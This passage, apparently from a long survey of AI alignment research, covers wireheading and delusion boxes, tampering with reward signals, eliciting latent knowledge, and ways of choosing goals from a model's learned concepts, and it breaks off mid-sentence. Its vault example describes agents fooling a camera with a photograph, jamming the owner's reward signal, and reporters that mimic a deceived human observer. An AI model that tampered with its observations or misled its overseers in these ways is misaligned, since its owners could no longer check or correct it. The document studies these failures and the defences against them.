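In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would choose to control their own inputs. They used idealised agents modelled on AIXI and gave them a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite an observation before receiving it:

$$o_t = d_t(o^{e}_t).$$

Here *o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>* is what the environment sends, and the agent chooses the function *d<sub>t</sub>* as part of its action. At the start, *d* passes everything through unchanged. The photograph in the vault is a crude version of the box.

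Take an agent whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. Let *P* be its probability that a working box exists, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using one. An agent that sets the box to output a reward of 1 can expect at least *P*. An agent that leaves the box alone can expect at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if it would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. The first number is larger when

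$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the vault's system gets a reward of 1 whenever the camera shows a diamond, and locking the doors achieves this 95% of the time, the threshold is 1/1.05, or about 95%. An agent that has tried the box a few times could easily be that sure. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to find out, and present their reasoning as arguments, not full proofs.

An agent with a goal defined on its observations also uses the box if the box produces the desired observations sooner than acting on the world would. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to give itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it generated itself. But the owner of the diamond did not want a security system that seeks knowledge.

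Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to alter the agent's program. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent now behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can fix its reward at 1 and still use the rest of its observations to look for danger. In the vault, such an agent would protect its computer and ignore the diamond.

### Utility over an inferred model

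Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model *q* of its environment, choosing the one that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations, with a preference for simpler models. It then assigns utility to the hidden states *z* of that model:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z} P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z).$$

For the vault, let *u<sub>q</sub>* be 1 if the diamond is in the vault in the morning and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the probability that the diamond is there, which is 0.95 for the locks and 0.40 for the photograph, so the agent locks the doors. The agent can tell these cases apart only because the history includes its actions. If it remembered the images but not that it had used the photograph, it would infer from the morning's image that the diamond was almost certainly safe.

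One of Hibbard's two worked examples has a hidden variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable. If it watches, it can predict the value on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It can also overwrite its observations, but it leaves them alone because if it kept overwriting them, it would have to guess every time and would average only 0.5.

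In this example, the agent protects its view because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing more from observing. Utility over hidden states removes the reward for fooling the camera but doesn't always give the agent a reason to keep the camera working. If the doors could be locked for good, the agent might let the camera break, and the owner could no longer check on it.

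The proposal also makes strong assumptions about the model. The model has to be accurate, although Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Because the agent learns the model after the designer has written the goal, the designer can only write a description, such as "the diamond", and Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can match it to a structure in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning until something does. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that will match. His evidence that the approach prevents self-delusion consists of the two examples.

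Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, add a condition. Split each state into the world *w* and the tampering *d*. Hibbard's argument works if

$$u(w,d)=u(w,\text{no tampering})$$

for every *w* and *d*. A model of the vault has a variable for what the camera reports as well as one for where the diamond is, and both are hidden states. If the matching algorithm attaches the goal to the camera's report, the agent will hang the photograph even though its utility is a function of its model. Small violations are tolerable. If tampering changes the utility of any situation by at most *ε*, it changes the expected utility of a plan by at most *ε*. The locks are ahead by 0.55 in the vault, so a smaller *ε* could not reverse the choice.

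### Learning the utility function

A designer who can't write the utility function might let the agent learn it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives the agent a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what the agent observes:

$$u(h)=\sum_{U} P(U\mid h)\;U(h).$$

This makes observations evidence about the goal, so an agent may have an incentive to control them. Suppose the system is 90% sure that the owner wants the diamond kept and 10% sure that the owner wants it gone. The owner sends a reward of 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise. The system could let the thieves in and jam the reward signal at 1. If it treats the signal as an accurate report of the owner's satisfaction, it becomes certain that the owner wanted the diamond gone and values the theft at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent which learns from reward in this way, without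 restriction, makes the same choices as one that maximises reward.

The remedy is to forbid some actions. The agent predicts the reward both from its model of the world, which includes jammed signals, and from its beliefs about what the owner wants. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action could lead to. For the jammed signal, the first prediction gives a reward of 1 with certainty and the second gives it a probability of 10%, so the action is forbidden. Among the remaining actions, keeping the diamond is worth 0.9 and losing it 0.1. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't choose an action for its effect on the agent's beliefs about the owner.

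This rule is attractive because the designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering, but it requires the two predictions to agree whenever there is no tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from a few situations known to be honest and working out beliefs about the owner that fit them. In their small experiments, with ten candidate utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen situations were enough. They analyse only a single action followed by a single reward, and leave open what happens if none of the candidates fits exactly. The candidates are also functions of the state of the world, so somebody still has to write them in terms of the agent's model.

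### Variables in a person's picture of the world

John Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem* explains why goals about the world are hard to write. He models a person as a textbook decision-maker with a causal model of the world, who chooses actions to maximise expected utility, E[*u*(*X*)]. Most of the variables *X* are latent, so the person has to infer them. For example, people infer the presence of a diamond or a thief from the light that reaches their eyes.

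The owner wants the diamond to be safe, not just to believe that it is. If a machine only had to raise the owner's estimate of E[*u*(*X*)], it could use the photograph. Yet *X* is a variable in the owner's model and may not correspond to anything outside that model. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the owner also wants the ghost in the vault to be content, a machine's accurate model of the vault will have no variable that matches this part of the goal.

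According to Wentworth, the machine can plan with its owner's model, which may predict badly, or with its own, which may not contain the owner's variables. Even a perfect model of the world would not solve this problem, because the variables come from the owner's model, which the machine's designers can't choose.

Asking the owner doesn't solve this problem. If the machine shows pictures of possible outcomes and asks for a ranking, it may learn that the owner dislikes pictures of thefts, and then favour thefts that don't show up in the pictures. If it lists its possible actions instead, the owner has to predict what each would do, and some may involve concepts the owner doesn't have. A premodern landowner, for example, could not have said whether to permit genetic engineering. Observing the owner's behaviour doesn't provide enough information either, because an owner who never finds out that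 the diamond is a fake acts the same whether or not they would have minded.

The problem is worse for some variables than for others. Wentworth argues that "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, so examining one tree helps to predict others, and an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. "Diamond" is probably similar, because representing diamonds helps a model predict what happens when people drop, cut or steal them. It's much less clear that the same is true of "rightfully mine", which the owner may also care about.

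### When a better model drops the variables

A goal that fits a machine's current model of the world may not fit a later one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to hold a region at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, so its goal no longer has a definite meaning. He calls this an ontological crisis.

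His proposal is to translate the new states back into the old ones. Let *U* be the utility function on the old states, and let *φ* assign each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of *U* over that distribution. To find *φ*, de Blanc also uses a map *ψ* in the other direction and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Write *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> and *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> for the tables of what action *x* does in the old and new models, and *A*<sub>0</sub> and *A*<sub>1</sub> for the tables of what the agent observes in each state. The search minimises

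$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where *D* measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. The first term, for example, compares the new model's forecast with one that goes through the old model: translate to the old states, apply the old forecast and translate back.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end, but then learns that there are five squares. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. In the best of ten runs, the map between the two models matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and matched the new middle square almost equally to the two old inner squares. The right end therefore kept a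 utility of 1 and all other squares got 0, as desired. If the goal had been the second square, the same map would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires models with finitely many states and unchanged actions and sensors, and it takes too much computation for large models. The vault example shows another weakness. Suppose the old model had only two states, "diamond present" and "diamond gone", and the camera showed which was true. The new model adds a third, "diamond gone, photograph in place", in which the camera still shows a diamond. The old model predicts that image only when the diamond is present. If no available action would reveal the photograph, the best match for the third state is therefore "diamond present", and the translated goal assigns a utility of 1 to a successful theft. A map based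 on matching predictions can't recover a distinction missing from the old model, even one the owner would make immediately.

### A reporter for the predictor

Christiano and colleagues address the same gap without changing the predictor's variables. They train a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the predictor forecasts an image of a diamond because someone will hang a photograph of one, its calculation must include the photograph somewhere. An honest reporter would answer "no", and the planner could reject the plan without anyone having to understand it.

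The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple situations in which people can be sure what happened, then hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. One, which the report calls the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's. If the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, and the person distinguishes only "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "abroad", the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and picks the matching answer. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the forecast video and the actions.

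With *z* for the predictor's internal state, *v* for the forecast video, *a* for the actions and *H* for a person's answer to a question *k*, training compares

$$R_{\text{translator}}(z,k)\quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{simulator}}(v,a,k)=H(v,a,k)\qquad\text{with}\qquad H(v,a,k).$$

The simulator matches the labels by definition, while the translator matches them wherever people are right. If people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. If people get ten wrong, the translator's correct answers to those ten are marked wrong, and only the simulator gets a perfect score. Collecting more answers of the same kind can't put the translator ahead. When the planner later finds a photograph good enough to fool a person, the translator reports that the diamond was stolen, but the simulator reports that it is still there.

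Training might still find the translator. The predictor already represents what is happening, so reading off the answer could be easier to learn than imitating a person's reasoning, and Christiano and colleagues find this plausible. They still reject the method because they want one that works in the worst case. One researcher proposes a training method, another describes a possible predictor for which it fails, and one such case is enough to reject it. They fear that a method that depends on favourable facts about present models could stop working soon after models surpass people. This standard is useful for finding flaws, but a counterexample shows only that a failure is possible, not how likely it is in a particular model.

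### Better answers to train on

The two reporters differ where people are wrong, so one remedy is to collect correct answers for those cases. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people and then say what happened. For example, someone who exploits one of a hundred software flaws knows which one they used, while an observer may never think of it. A reporter that imitates the observer would then be penalized, but one that imitates an ideally thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, would not be. That reporter would still fail later, when the planner used a physical effect that no person knows about.

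Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants teach people whatever science they need. Even if the assistants are honest, ordinary training may find useful patterns with far less computation than it takes to discover them and explain them understandably. A network might predict how proteins fold long before another could explain why they fold that way. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed people that the available resources allow and still miss tampering that only the predictor understands.

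The most ambitious suggestion is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have people adopt them. But the best predictive picture might no longer contain the concepts "diamond" or "thief". People using it could forecast the camera's images perfectly and have no way to tell whether the diamond was safe. The people who are supposed to provide the answers would then face de Blanc's crisis themselves.

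The report offers more hope if people can inspect the finished model. If aliens gave us the program that runs our universe, we might recognise ourselves in it much faster than we could have written it. Recognising the right translation may likewise be easier than discovering the model. The researchers had no procedure for this, and they say in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that they don't know how to do direct translation.

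### Replies and partial successes

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one of several partial solutions from a contest. It uses pairs of situations with identical forecast images, one with the real diamond and one with a hacked camera. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, because it has only the images. Training could therefore reward a reporter for answers that differ between the two situations. This excludes the pure simulator without requiring anyone to know which situation is which. But a dishonest reporter could still earn the reward by imitating a person and changing its answer according to some irrelevant hidden fact, such as whether the vault's fan was running.

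The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes detecting when a model reaches a prediction in an unusual way, instead of translating what the model knows into human terms. Suppose a model predicts that a vault's camera will show a diamond. Normally, that prediction depends on the part of the model that tracks the diamond. If someone puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the same prediction depends on the part that tracks what is in front of the lens. An alarm for such changes could work even if nobody could explain what either part represents. But a harmless change, such as a new lamp in the vault, might also alter how the model reaches its prediction, so a useful alarm has to distinguish such changes from tampering.

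Maes and colleagues used small networks, which are simple reporters, to read the gripper's position and rotation from LeWorldModel's latent states. Their mixed results show that a predictor trained only on images and actions can contain usable facts about objects, but that a fact the owner needs may be missing or hard to recover. These results don't test the choice between translator and simulator, because the labels were true values taken from the simulated environment rather than human judgments, and the camera images weren't misleading.

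The same access to the truth suggests a practical way to train a reporter for the vault. In a simulator, engineers can steal the diamond, hang the photograph and label the result correctly, so training penalizes a reporter that imitates a fooled observer. This should help against tampering that resembles the simulated cases, but Christiano and colleagues' objection still applies to tricks that the simulator's designers did not think of or that its physics leaves out, and a strong planner has reason to find those. The case for honest reporting is stronger when the question is simple and the theft is unambiguous, and they concentrate their work on such cases. A model that predicts what people say about diamonds very probably has the information to answer whether one has left the room, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the reporter will use it.

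## Choosing a goal from the concepts a model has learned

A reporter would translate a predictor's internal state into answers that people can check, but a designer might also use that state directly. A model that accurately predicts video or text about people has probably formed concepts such as "diamond", "thief" or "what the owner wants", and the designer could pick one as the planner's goal. Seth Herd named this family of proposals "goals selected from learned knowledge" in 2024.

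Herd compares this approach with reinforcement learning, in which a designer rewards good outcomes and hopes that the right goal forms. A reward is a single number, whereas a prediction error covers everything the model observed, so prediction should build richer concepts. Selecting a concept also takes less information than building one. If a model has a million concepts, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single one out, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue similarly that because babies learn new words from a handful of examples, they must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word.

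Choosing a goal from learned concepts differs less from training with reward when developers first train a model on prediction and then adjust it with rewards, since the rewards may mostly select among concepts the model already has. Herd also concedes that the designer may choose the wrong concept, or that the right one may not fit unfamiliar situations. He adds that nobody can know a network's concepts completely, and that further learning in any part of the network can change how a concept works. He therefore favours a modest goal, roughly "do what I mean and check with me", and expects developers to keep the ability to correct the system.

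### From a concept to a score

Charlie Steiner outlined one version in 2019. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) and *Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen et al., 2022) propose others, as does Steve Byrnes.

| Proposal | What a person supplies | Where the goal comes from | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner | A sentence | A representation shared by text and world states | A direction in that representation |
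| Wentworth | A choice of target and tools for reading the network | Inspection of the network | A new target for a search that the network has learned |
| Byrnes | Examples of the concept, such as labelled video | Neural activity that accompanies the examples | A high value for plans that activate the concept |
| Gillen and colleagues | A way to recognise one person, the operator | The operator's behaviour, as the world model represents it | A utility function over latent states |

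Steiner would train one model on both text and sensory data, so that a description and the situation it describes have similar latent states. Much of the data can be unpaired, with a smaller set of situations paired with descriptions to link the text and sensory data. A sentence such as "human values are satisfied" then defines a direction in the latent space, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted results lie far in that direction.

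The Grounded World Model does something similar on a small scale when it compares predicted clips with an instruction. Its success depended heavily on which embedding model it used.

Steiner presented his idea largely to examine its flaws. One objection was that a model can predict the text accompanying a scene most accurately by representing the text's physical source, such as somebody typing at a keyboard. The agent could then satisfy its goal by taking over the keyboard. Steiner replied that training on unpaired data favours patterns that language and the world share. The model should therefore represent this plan as "somebody has taken over the keyboard", which matches the goal poorly. He was less sure that this would hold for a model with unlimited data and computing power.

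Wentworth assumes that training has already produced a network that plans using a general-purpose search and has concepts people can recognise. With good enough tools, a designer would find the search and the desired concept, then make that concept the search's target. The goal would no longer depend on what training happened to produce, but somebody would still have to choose it. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in a network's concepts than "human values". He would not rely on the method for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

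Several commenters doubted that trained networks contain a search of this kind. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines search with specialised rules for judging which positions lead to a win. Those rules and its stored endgames would be of little use if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answered that a search can generate its own rules of thumb by dropping constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives straight-line distance, which works for any start and goal. This rule is reasonable for a search that continues until it reaches the goal, but it kept the short-sighted planner stuck behind its wall.

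This disagreement matters less for the agents described so far. A CEM planner has a hand-written search and a replaceable score, so a designer only needs to find the concept. Part of the problem returns when a planner relies on learned shortcuts, as MuZero does. Its network learned which moves to propose while it was trained on one reward, so it may never propose the moves that a new goal requires.

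Byrnes has in mind a system organised somewhat like a brain, in which a world model produces thoughts, including plans, and a separate value function rates them. In the simplest version, the value of a plan is a weighted sum over concepts:

$$V(\text{plan})=\sum_c v_c\,a_c(\text{plan}),$$

where *a<sub>c</sub>* is how strongly the plan activates concept *c* and *v<sub>c</sub>* is the value of that concept. The designer would set *v<sub>c</sub>* very high for "human flourishing" and perhaps to zero for everything else. To find the concept, the designer could show the system videos and record which units respond when somebody says "human flourishing".

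The units might instead respond to somebody saying those words. Suppose a designer looks for "the diamond is safe" in the vault system by recording which units respond when a guard reports that it is safe, but the guard only looks at the camera. Locking the doors gives a 95% chance of a safe diamond and a 95% chance of a good report. Hanging the photograph gives 40% and 99%. If the direction the designer found is a mixture of "safe", with weight *w*, and "reported safe", with weight 1 − *w*, the locks score 0.95 and the photograph scores 0.99 − 0.59*w*. The planner chooses the locks once *w* exceeds about 7%. An impure concept can therefore be good enough to choose correctly between two particular plans, although a search over many plans would be more likely to expose its errors. Byrnes suggests checking when the units respond and what they connect to before changing any values.

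If every other value were set to zero, the agent would have to work out from scratch, each time, that recharging its battery helps people flourish. To avoid this, Byrnes would let useful steps acquire some value of their own, but the agent might then pursue them at the expense of the original goal. He calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would turn out well.

### Inferring the operator's goal

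Gillen and colleagues infer the goal from the operator's predicted behavior, so nobody has to name it. They assume an agent like EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that needs less data, but with a hand-written search and a world model trained only on prediction. As the world model improves, it better predicts what the operator will do and what they would do in hypothetical situations. One program extracts the operator's policy *π* from the world model, and another infers which utility function *U*, defined on sequences of latent states, the policy serves. The search then looks for actions that lead to high *U*.

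The inference weighs simplicity against competence:

$$P(U\mid\pi)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi')\ge \mathbb{E}\,U(\pi)\,\big]}.$$

*K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*, so each extra bit halves the weight of a goal, as it does for an environment in AIXI. The denominator is the probability that a randomly drawn policy *π′*, put in the operator's place, would do at least as well as the operator, judged by *U*. The expectations average over the worlds the agent considers possible. If only one random policy in 1,000 does as well, the weight of *U* rises by a factor of 1,000, offsetting about ten bits of description. The proportionality sign means the weights have to be divided by their total to give probabilities.

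Suppose a tenant decides each hour for ten hours whether to run the heater, and runs it every hour except the seventh. The random policies flip a coin each hour, which gives 1,024 equally likely sequences. The description lengths below are invented.

| Possible goal | Description | Random policies that do as well | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room at the end | 3 bits | 11 of 1,024 | 11.6 | 81.6% |
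| Heater on in every hour except the seventh | 9 bits | 1 of 1,024 | 2.0 | 14.0% |
| Nothing matters | 1 bit | 1,024 of 1,024 | 0.5 | 3.5% |
| A cold room at the end | 3 bits | 1,023 of 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.9% |

The formula mostly attributes the seventh hour to a lapse. Treating that hour as a wish would explain the behaviour perfectly, but this explanation takes six more bits to describe and gains only about 3.5 bits in competence. Gillen and colleagues hope to handle human irrationality in general this way.

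The formula works less well for a goal that somebody pursues badly. If the tenant had run the heater in only six of the ten hours, 386 of the random policies would have left the room at least as warm. The weight of "a warm room" would fall to 0.33, less than the weight of "nothing matters". Gillen and colleagues acknowledge that people may be so bad at pursuing what they would endorse that the formula finds a simple goal they would reject. Gillen and colleagues think this is the less likely case. They also suggest that the competence factor should stop rising near perfection, since people are not perfect agents.

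Random policies are easy to draw when they are coin flips. In a neural world model, someone first has to find the computation that produces the operator's behaviour, then rerun the model with different behaviour in its place. Gillen and colleagues say it is unclear even in principle how to identify such computations in a network. A mathematical theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism offers an answer, but nobody can apply it to a trained network. The implementation by Gillen and colleagues used only very small sets of policies, environments and utility functions.

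The program must also pick the right agent. A chess program has a simpler goal than a person and pursues it more competently, so the formula alone would favour the chess program. A related proposal, PreDCA, narrows the choice to agents whose actions caused the AI to exist. By the end of the project, one researcher considered unintended goals in the learned components the plan's main problem. Another had come to doubt that an agent with a hand-written search would reach general intelligence.

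### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

The formula's assumption of competence is essential. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The planner turns rewards into behaviour *π*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. They show that without an assumption of competence, even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't tell the following descriptions apart.

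| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Follows *π* whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what *π* does, otherwise 0 | Wants to do exactly what he does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what *π* does, otherwise 0 | Hates everything he does and always chooses the worst action |
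| A realistic planner with its treatment of reward reversed | The negative of a realistic reward | Wants a cold room and reliably works against it |

Any reward is consistent with any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. An agent that doesn't know which reward is right also can't protect itself by acting cautiously. For any policy, there is some reward under which the agent's regret, the value it loses compared with the best policy, is at least half the maximum possible.

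Scientists usually choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. Any such program also gives the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The first three descriptions in the table need only that program and a few fixed instructions, so they are close to the minimum. The fourth takes a realistic description and adds two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. (The result assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true description happens to be the shortest.)

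They also conjecture that a realistic description is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about which behaviour is irrational also vary between cultures, and people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

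One critic replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. A physicist could describe the universe by taking its entire history as the "initial conditions" and adding laws that do nothing. This description fits every observation and is easy to construct from the history. A realistic planner and reward might likewise be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't address the pair of minus signs. They cancel when someone only wants to predict the tenant, but not when an AI system keeps the inferred reward and replaces the planner with its own, much better one.

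Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge each other's wants must share "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. Gillen and colleagues make one such assumption, that people do better than chance at getting what they want. In the heater example, it reduces the probability of the reversed goal to 0.9%. The goal of doing exactly what the person does is harder to exclude. If the random policies are more likely to be simple ones, this goal gains about as many bits from competence as its description takes, however long the record is. A realistic goal becomes more probable than this one only if the person pursues it well enough to gain more bits than its description takes.

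In the other three proposals, a person adds information by choosing a sentence or a concept. Text contains many examples of people calling some actions mistakes and others choices, and a model could learn their shared assumptions by learning to predict that text. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the resulting concept may be closer to "what people would say she wants" than to what she wants, and it may include people's common mistakes about each other.

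### Finding a concept and using it

All four proposals require the model to represent something suitable as a goal. Wentworth and Lorell think there is ample evidence that people and neural networks often form the same concepts. They cite Cunningham and colleagues, who in 2023 used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in language models. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to express a model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They also cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that different networks largely converge on common representations. This evidence is encouraging for concepts such as "bicycle", but less so for "human flourishing", which Byrnes himself describes as a not very coherent bundle of associations.

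Experiments with planning models from 2026 show that a model can lack a concept even when it concerns something clearly visible. A designer could select the gripper's position as a goal in LeWorldModel's latent state, but the state contains little information about the gripper's rotation. Models trained for prediction learn concepts that help with prediction, which may not include the one the designer wants.

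A learned concept helps with planning only if the planner uses it. In the tests by Sakib and colleagues, the encoder's features contained the object's location, but the distance to the goal image mostly reflected the robot's arm. Selecting the goal from the model's concepts would mean scoring plans on the readout alone. If *w* is the direction for the object's distance from its target, the cost is *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*ẑ<sub>H</sub>* instead of the distance between complete latent states. This cost leaves out irrelevant details, but it also doesn't penalize plans that disturb the rest of the scene, as matching a whole goal image incidentally does.

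Researchers can also steer a network by adding a concept's direction to its internal state while it runs, but this is different from giving a planner a goal. Suppose *w* is the direction for "warm room". Replacing the current latent state *z* with *z* + *αw* makes the predictor continue as if the room were already warm, so a planner would be less likely to turn on the heater. Scoring plans by *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*ẑ<sub>H</sub>* instead makes the planner turn it on. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a direction affects what the network computes, but it is only indirect evidence that a planner could safely use that direction as its goal.

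### When a concept carries over between models

A person and a machine may predict the same events with different latent variables, which is the difficulty behind the pointers problem. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent, Alice, can be certain that her latent variable Λ<sup>A</sup> is a function of whatever latent variable Λ<sup>B</sup> another agent, Bob, uses. They consider two observations, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, to which both agents assign the same probabilities. They call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

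- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*<sub>1</sub> provides no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>.
- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone and also from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

Suppose two accurate thermometers hang at opposite ends of a living room. You can closely estimate the room's temperature from either reading, and if you already know the temperature, you learn almost nothing about one reading from the other. The temperature is therefore approximately natural.

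If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's variable determines Alice's. Bob's variable captures everything the two observations have in common. Alice's variable can be read from either observation, so it is part of what they have in common. Naturalness is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent variable, because the two observations are independent once *X*<sub>1</sub> is known. If Alice's variable can't be read from *X*<sub>1</sub>, translation from that version of Bob's model fails.

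The result survives small errors in the conditions. If mediation holds to within *ε*<sub>med</sub> bits and redundancy to within *ε*<sub>red</sub>, then

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where *H* is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's variable when Bob's is known. In one of their examples, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Alice's variable is the side that comes up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the bias. The second batch reveals Alice's variable with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines it to within about 0.12 bits.

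However, the agents' predictions have to match closely. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example with two strings of a million random bits each. The strings' shared content is a natural latent variable, which has a million bits if the strings are always identical and none if they are independent. Suppose Alice is nearly certain they are identical, Bob is nearly certain they are independent, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup>. Their predictions then differ by at most about 50 bits on the usual measure, which is tiny for strings of this length, but their natural latent variables differ by a million bits.

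Redundancy is also a strict requirement. Cold weather may fog a mirror and give somebody goose bumps, but neither reveals the exact temperature. A coarser fact, such as whether it is cold enough for both, might meet the requirement. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell said they had proved that a variable meeting the strict requirement always exists, approximately, when one meeting a looser version does. The proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, turned out to contain an invalid step, and they announced a new one a year later, in August 2026. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result, but the range of ordinary concepts it covers does.

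The vault also shows that a guarantee of agreement based on ordinary conditions may not apply once a planner acts. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> be the camera's morning image and *X*<sub>2</sub> a jeweller's inspection. If an image of the diamond is false on one morning in 1,000, seeing it leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. By this measure, "the diamond is in the vault" is very nearly natural, so the owner and the machine should be able to agree on it. But the measure is an average over ordinary mornings. If a planner hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, false images become normal and the guarantee no longer applies.

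### Further learning and unfamiliar plans

Freezing the model after selecting a concept keeps the concept's meaning fixed but prevents the agent from learning anything new. If learning continues, each proposal needs a way to keep the goal referring to the intended concept. Wentworth would reset the search's target regularly during training. In Steiner's scheme, the planner can re-encode the sentence after every update, so the goal changes with the representation, which may improve or worsen it. Gillen and colleagues would infer the utility function again from the improved world model. They warn that if the model comes to describe the world in very unfamiliar terms, a strange goal may have a shorter description than a human one.

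Byrnes's proposal depends most on timing. The designer has to make the change after the system has learned the concept but before it is able and motivated to resist. The system keeps learning after the change, and one concept may split into several. Byrnes says the designer would have no control over which of them the system then cares about.

Unfamiliar plans can fit some parts of a concept and not others, even when the model has stopped learning. Byrnes gives the example of people who want to alter their bodies or minds. Their lives might go very well, but "transhuman flourishing" is a weaker match for "human flourishing", so an agent that values the match might try to prevent the change. Gillen and colleagues' proposal could in principle handle such cases better, because the world model can predict how the operator would respond to situations that have never occurred. But those predictions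 are hardest to check in these cases. Gillen and colleagues also haven't settled how long the sequences of latent states should be. Short sequences can't represent a wish about how something happens over many years, and very long ones are hard to compute with.

Herd's modest goal avoids some of these cases, since an agent that checks with its user can ask before doing something unusual. But this goal is harder to find in a network than "human flourishing". Videos show many people flourishing, whereas the concept "I am being helpful and open to correction" refers to the system itself. To identify it from neural activity, a designer would have to observe the system while it is sincerely helpful, but a system that only pretends to be helpful would behave the same way.

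## Plans that exploit errors in the prediction or the score

The prediction and the score are both estimates, however the designer obtains the score. Both can be wrong, and searching for the highest estimate favours plans that these errors make look better than they are.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all equally good, with a true score of 0. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The winner is simply the plan with the largest error. Write Φ(*x*) for the share of the normal distribution below *x* and φ(*x*) for its density. The probability that all *n* errors are below *x* is Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the largest error is on average

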